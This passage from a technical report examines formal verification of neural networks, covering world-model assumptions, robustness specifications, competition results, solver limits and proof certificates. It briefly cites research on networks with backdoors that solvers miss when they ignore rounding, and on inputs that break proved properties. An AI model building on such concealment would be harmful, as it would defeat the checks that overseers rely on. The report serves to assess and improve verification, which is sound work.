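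That reply works well for the car. Anyone can read that the wind must not shift by more than 1 and then measure it. The results of a thousand test drives would also depend on the weather, but nobody would have written down how. Writing the assumption down doesn't make it true, though. In the May 2025 talk, Daggitt treats the world model as something users build in other software, to which Vehicle exports the proved specification. Vehicle cannot detect a bad model of the wind.

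Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps supports a belief in safety of at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. Suppose the car's assumptions fail once in a million steps, with ten steps a second. This lower bound falls to 37% after 28 hours of driving and keeps falling towards zero, though a real car would survive many gusts that break the assumptions. An infinite-horizon proof about the model gives an infinite-horizon guarantee about the world only if the assumptions never fail. People can prove more than Dickson's "short periods of time" suggests, but the phrase is closer to right about how much assurance those proofs give on a real road.

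Ammann, in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), replies to Dickson that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as its limits contain what happens. For example, a claim that the temperature stays below 50 can be true without specifying the exact temperature. Similarly, the car's world model doesn't predict the wind and assumes only a limit on how fast it changes. Somebody has to choose a limit wide enough to be true and narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

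Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a cautious backup controller if observations contradict the model. Such a monitor is easy to design for the car. It takes the newest sensor reading, subtracts twice the previous one, adds the one before that, and subtracts the controller's last output. The result is one wind shift plus some sensor errors, and it can't exceed 2 if the assumptions hold. A larger value proves that an assumption has failed. But sensor errors could mask a shift of 1.5, and by the time the monitor detects a gust, the gust has already moved the car. A monitor like this helps only if the system has some margin to recover, and the car's specification leaves none.

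Other critics doubt that the approach will extend to difficult cases. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers on it overclaim. A commenter on Ammann's post called the larger programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. The car and the dosing device show that the parts fit together, but their world models are short enough to print on a page, so they are not evidence that anyone can write a usable model of a city street. Ammann concedes that the approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids, but not chatbots.

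Ammann wrote in May 2026 that ARIA's programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand, moved the £18 million for it into tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. Medical devices and other physical systems come later. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects on proofs about widely used software and hardware. Ammann gives the urgent need and the speed of AI progress as reasons for the change, not any failure of world models. But the programme now starts with software, where Dickson's objection has least force because a program is already a system of symbols. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will still have to check assumptions such as the limit on the wind.

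### A "toy scenario" and a proposal

Daggitt and colleagues concede in the *Vehicle* paper that the car is "a toy scenario", chosen partly because it fits in a paper. Real environments are far more complicated, and a real controller also has to reach its destination and avoid obstacles. The researchers see the challenge as building systems whose safety-critical properties people can verify without specifying everything else, which the network is free to optimise.

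Their two cases already have this form. The car's controller may output any value within 1.25 of $y - 2x$, and it could use that freedom to give a smoother ride. The dosing network may output any dose up to the limit, and it can be trained to find the most effective one.

In cases this simple, however, the safety part may not need a neural solver. Both specifications use a short formula to set the range of allowed outputs for given readings. Ordinary software could calculate that range at each step and move any output outside it back in. The theorem-prover half of the argument would then apply to any network, including an unverified one. Ammann describes a related design in which a simple backup controller takes over whenever the advanced one is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover. The solver also shows that the network's outputs never need correcting, which matters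 more when the specification is too complex for a few lines of code to enforce.

The proposal also depends on knowing which goals are safety-critical. Staying on the road and avoiding collisions are both safety-critical, but they conflict when the only way around an obstacle is off the road. The drug-dosing specification prevents overdoses and leaves effectiveness to training, but too little antibiotic can be as dangerous as too much. To rule out underdosing as well, the team would need a model of the infection, and their world model contains only the drug.

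## Image classifiers and larger networks: where verification stops

The car's controller takes two numbers and the dosing network takes five, and a short formula defines what each may output. An image classifier takes hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which images show a 7. Researchers therefore usually verify robustness instead, which means that a small change to an image doesn't change the classifier's answer.

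### Robustness of a digit classifier

Let $\hat{x}$ be an image of a handwritten digit and $f$ the network that scores it. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness around $\hat{x}$ as

$$\forall x:\ \|\hat{x} - x\| \leq \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \leq \delta$$

Here $x$ is any altered version of the image, $\epsilon$ limits the alteration, and $\delta$ limits the resulting change in the scores. The example command in Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the full range.

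The formula doesn't quite match the description in words. Suppose the network scores a picture 0.51 for "3" and 0.49 for "8", and an alteration swaps the two scores. Each score has moved by only 0.02, so the network passes with $\delta = 0.05$, yet its answer has changed. A network that gives every image the same scores passes for any $\delta$. The digit specification written in Vehicle instead requires the correct label to score higher than each of the other nine for every allowed alteration. People can easily train for one version and verify the other. Cordeiro and colleagues cite *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2022), by Marco Casadio, Daggitt and others, on mismatches between training and verification.

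The single line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines in the original VNN-LIB format because no variable in that format can represent a whole image. The network in Cordeiro and colleagues' example has 792 inputs and 10 outputs. At one line each, declaring them takes 802 lines, and setting a lower and an upper limit for every input takes another 1,584. That makes 2,386 lines before any constraints on the scores. Whoever writes the file also has to negate the property by hand, since the format can only describe a counterexample. In Vehicle, the same property takes a few dozen lines whatever the size of the image, and the compiler reads the images from a data file.

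### Is there anything adequate to specify?

A better language for writing properties doesn't help if there is no good property to write. Moving a handwritten 7 one pixel to the right can turn pixels along its edges from black to white, a change of 1, so the moved image lies far outside the region that $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows, even though any person would still read it as a 7. But increasing $\epsilon$ soon makes the requirement too strict. At 0.5, a plain grey square lies within the permitted distance of every possible image, so the classifier would have to call it both a 3 and a 7. No theory of handwriting determines which value between 0.1 and 0.5 to use.

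Cordeiro and colleagues trace the difficulty to the set of inputs that a network will receive in use, which they call the data manifold. A specification should cover those inputs and no others, but in most cases nobody can define them mathematically. Researchers usually specify a small region around each training image instead. This is why Daggitt and colleagues concede that their method does not easily suit language and vision.

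Some researchers try to verify classifiers against meaningful changes to an image instead of changes to separate pixels. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark from the Marabou team that attaches an image generator to a digit classifier, so that the solver searches over ways of slanting the digit. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which makes the generator part of the specification. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers real camera movements in a room, but only minute ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree sideways.

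For language, Casadio, Komendantskaya and two co-authors contributed a benchmark called safeNLP, based on the method in *NLP Verification*, which Daggitt co-wrote. One of its two data sets contains questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, because European law requires an honest answer. The team starts from one such question and generates variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The team draws the smallest box that contains all the variants, and the solver tries to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as that kind of question.

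The classifier has 30 inputs and about 4,200 parameters. Nobody verifies Sentence-BERT. A user may phrase the question in a way that lands outside every box, and a box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The authors suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger system, which seems a fair description of its value, but a proof about the filter guarantees nothing about the chatbot's replies.

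### How large a network solvers can handle

Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, quickly in every case. Edoardo Manino, a co-author of the position paper, has a benchmark that shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might require "a or b or not c", which fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The neuron $\max(0,\ c - a - b)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven combinations of 0s and 1s. With one such neuron for each requirement, and a few more to penalise values between 0 and 1, some input brings every penalty to zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A solver that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

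Typical cases are easier to verify than the worst case. According to the Vehicle manual, networks with a few wide layers are generally easier than those with many narrow ones, and a property is quick to check when the network is far from the boundary between satisfying and violating it. Some runs still take hours or days, so the *Vehicle* paper's figure of up to millions of neurons for solvers is an upper limit for favourable cases.

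The annual competition, VNN-COMP, shows in more detail what researchers attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 problems. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, where the original solver needed from seconds to days. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Parameter counts alone are therefore a misleading measure of difficulty, because a huge network may be manageable when almost all of its input stays fixed.

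For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically to be easy to certify, then gave alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading solver, up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows how often it finished. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The permitted change is measured in brightness levels out of 255. The last column is the correctly classified images minus those the solver proved and those on which it ran out of time.

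| Data and permitted change | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Out of time | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
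| TinyImageNet, 1 level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

In the first two rows, the wider network is more accurate but has fewer proofs. The share of images with a counterexample hardly differs, so the wider network is probably no more fragile, and the solver just times out more often. Across all six networks, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, which amounts to almost 35 days of computing without an answer. Accuracy also drops sharply when Kaulen trains for larger changes, although a change of eight brightness levels is still slight.

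Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, and the permitted change is one brightness level. Daggitt and colleagues write that networks often have millions or billions of parameters, and one with a billion would be more than 13,000 times as large as these transformers. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, lists large language models among the systems that need new techniques. Faster solvers would remove one obstacle, but someone would still have to specify what counts as a correct answer.

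### Which questions a solver accepts

A solver may be unable to verify even a small network with a clear requirement, because of the requirement's form. Marabou is the only solver that the Vehicle manual lists for direct use, and it accepts only linear constraints. A specification may add variables or multiply them by constants, but it can't contain $x \cdot x$ or $x \cdot y$. This excludes a lot of ordinary physics. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so "brake if the obstacle is closer than the braking distance" is not linear when both speed and distance vary.

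The ban on alternating "for every" with "there exists" rules out the natural safety requirement that, whatever the other aircraft does, some manoeuvre avoids it. The solver can refute an ordinary "for every" claim by finding one bad input and running the network to check it. Refuting the aircraft requirement would take a bad move by the other aircraft and a proof that every possible manoeuvre fails against it. Vehicle rejects such specifications and points to the part responsible, which is useful because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

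Researchers have often worked around these limits by altering the network. A power-grid benchmark has sines and cosines built into its network because VNN-LIB had no way to express them. Another group was studying database indexes that use a tree of small networks, which solvers couldn't handle, so it trained one larger network to replace the tree. Any proof then applies to the replacement, not to the tree that a database would run.

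VNN-LIB 2.0 removes part of the problem by also allowing non-linear operations. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. Four in the secondary track, including a non-linear cruise-control problem, existed only in that format. Tools could read most of the new files and fell back on the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't support.

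Daggitt and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Vehicle already supports non-linear specifications, but that existing non-linear solvers could not yet read the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. They had therefore not tried Vehicle on the standard benchmarks for neural controllers, which need non-linear specifications.

### Why training towards a specification is not enough

Vehicle's loss function turns a specification into a number, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In one of the translations Daggitt describes in the May 2025 talk, true counts as 0 and false as 1, and "a and b" becomes $a + b - ab$, which is 0 only when both parts are 0.

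"For every input" has no such simple translation, so Vehicle samples inputs and combines the results, which can miss faults between the samples. If a controller breaks its specification on one millionth of its input range, 10,000 random samples will miss the fault 99% of the time. Training may also stop before the loss reaches 0, especially if the network has to fit data as well. In the talk, Daggitt lists the meaning of soundness for sampled specifications as an open problem. He suggests a definition in which the number of samples grows without limit, which no real training run can achieve. Daggitt and colleagues say in the *Vehicle* paper that this kind of training does not guarantee that the network meets its specification, so a solver still has to check the finished network.

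### What a "yes" rests on

Most solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A network performs thousands or millions of additions, and their order can vary with the hardware. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard devised a search for inputs on which a network run with rounding violates a property that a solver has proved for exact arithmetic. They also cite Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a solver cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

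A solver's counterexample can also disappear on the real machine. The competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 to address this. A submitted input must now lie exactly within the specified range, so the ACAS Xu counterexample with a heading just below the limit would not count. The organisers also run each input through one fixed version of the standard software. Outputs that miss the required violation by up to 0.0001 earn points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even the fixed software rounds numbers, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

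For a small controller, a safety margin could close much of this gap. If the solver proved that the bracketed expression in the car's specification stays below 1.2, and rounding could shift the output by at most 0.05, the deployed controller would still meet the limit of 1.25. Image networks are harder because the software that runs them may switch between algorithms for the same operation. One competitor, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Many deployed networks also use numbers with as few as four bits, and Daggitt and colleagues say that how best to verify these networks is an open problem.

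A "yes" can also be wrong because of a bug in the solver. VNN-COMP therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof. In 2026 the second-placed tool was vibecheck, whose developers used the AI coding agent Claude Code to write it over two months. That is an impressive result, but people may increasingly rely on solvers whose code no person has read closely.

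The theorem prover inherits these risks because it accepts the solver's result through Vehicle without checking it. Trusting Vehicle's own compiler is another worry, but Daggitt and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a difference in meaning between Vehicle and the theorem prover is unlikely because Vehicle's language is deliberately small. They also give a written proof that the translation preserves meaning, assuming Vehicle's type-checker and related components work correctly.

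Vehicle stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the network, which can be used to detect retraining. But according to the Vehicle manual, the tool will not detect changes made to the file while verification is running. A matching hash also provides no evidence that the solver's original result was correct.

Proof certificates address that last point. The toy network from the start of the report, whose output must not be negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1, shows how they work. When $x_1 \geq x_2$, the output is $2x_2$, and the certificate proves the bound by doubling the known fact $x_2 \geq 0$. When $x_1 < x_2$, the output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the certificate adds $x_1 \geq 0$ and $x_2 \geq 0$. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every allowed input and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't have to repeat the solver's search, and it can be short enough for someone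 to prove correct.

Marabou can already produce certificates of this kind. Its own checker uses rounded arithmetic, while a separate checker written in Imandra uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect certificates to Vehicle, but had not done so by August 2026. Certificates would remove the need to trust the solver's search, but the implementation gap would remain because they still describe the ideal network.

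### Proofs among tests and monitors

Khlaaf and Ryan, who both worked at the safety consultancy Adelard, assessed such proofs in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on self-driving vehicles. They consider robustness around individual images weak evidence, because nobody can list all the images a car will encounter, and they find it unclear which safety claim it would support. They are more positive about proofs for functions that engineers could also have written as ordinary code, and they consider Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, promising for that purpose. They regard cameras and other perception systems as unsuitable because the specifications for these systems have no clear bounds.

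The guidance cites nothing later than 2020, and solvers have improved a great deal since. But the objection is about what people can specify, and on that Khlaaf and Ryan agree closely with what Daggitt and his co-authors concede. ACAS Xu, the car and the dosing device all belong to the class they favour.

Khlaaf and Ryan also examined the code around the network, which neural solvers do not analyse. They ran a standard bug-finding tool on the software for YOLO, a widely used object detector. Among other faults, it found unchecked memory operations that could cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. A proof about the network file would not apply to a program running with different weights, and the file's hash would still match. For other faults, which could crash the detector or stop it from starting, they recommend having a safe state to fall back on and checking that the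 detector is still running, though that check would not reveal wrong weights.

Newcomb and Ochoa likewise consider both proofs made in advance and methods that check or restrict a system while it runs, and they found little real-world validation of any of them. For a car that has to see the road, a sensible approach would be to prove properties of the steering controller, test the vision system in as many conditions as possible, and monitor the sensor error while driving. The crosswind proof assumes that this error never exceeds 0.25, but no current solver can prove that if the position reading comes from a camera.
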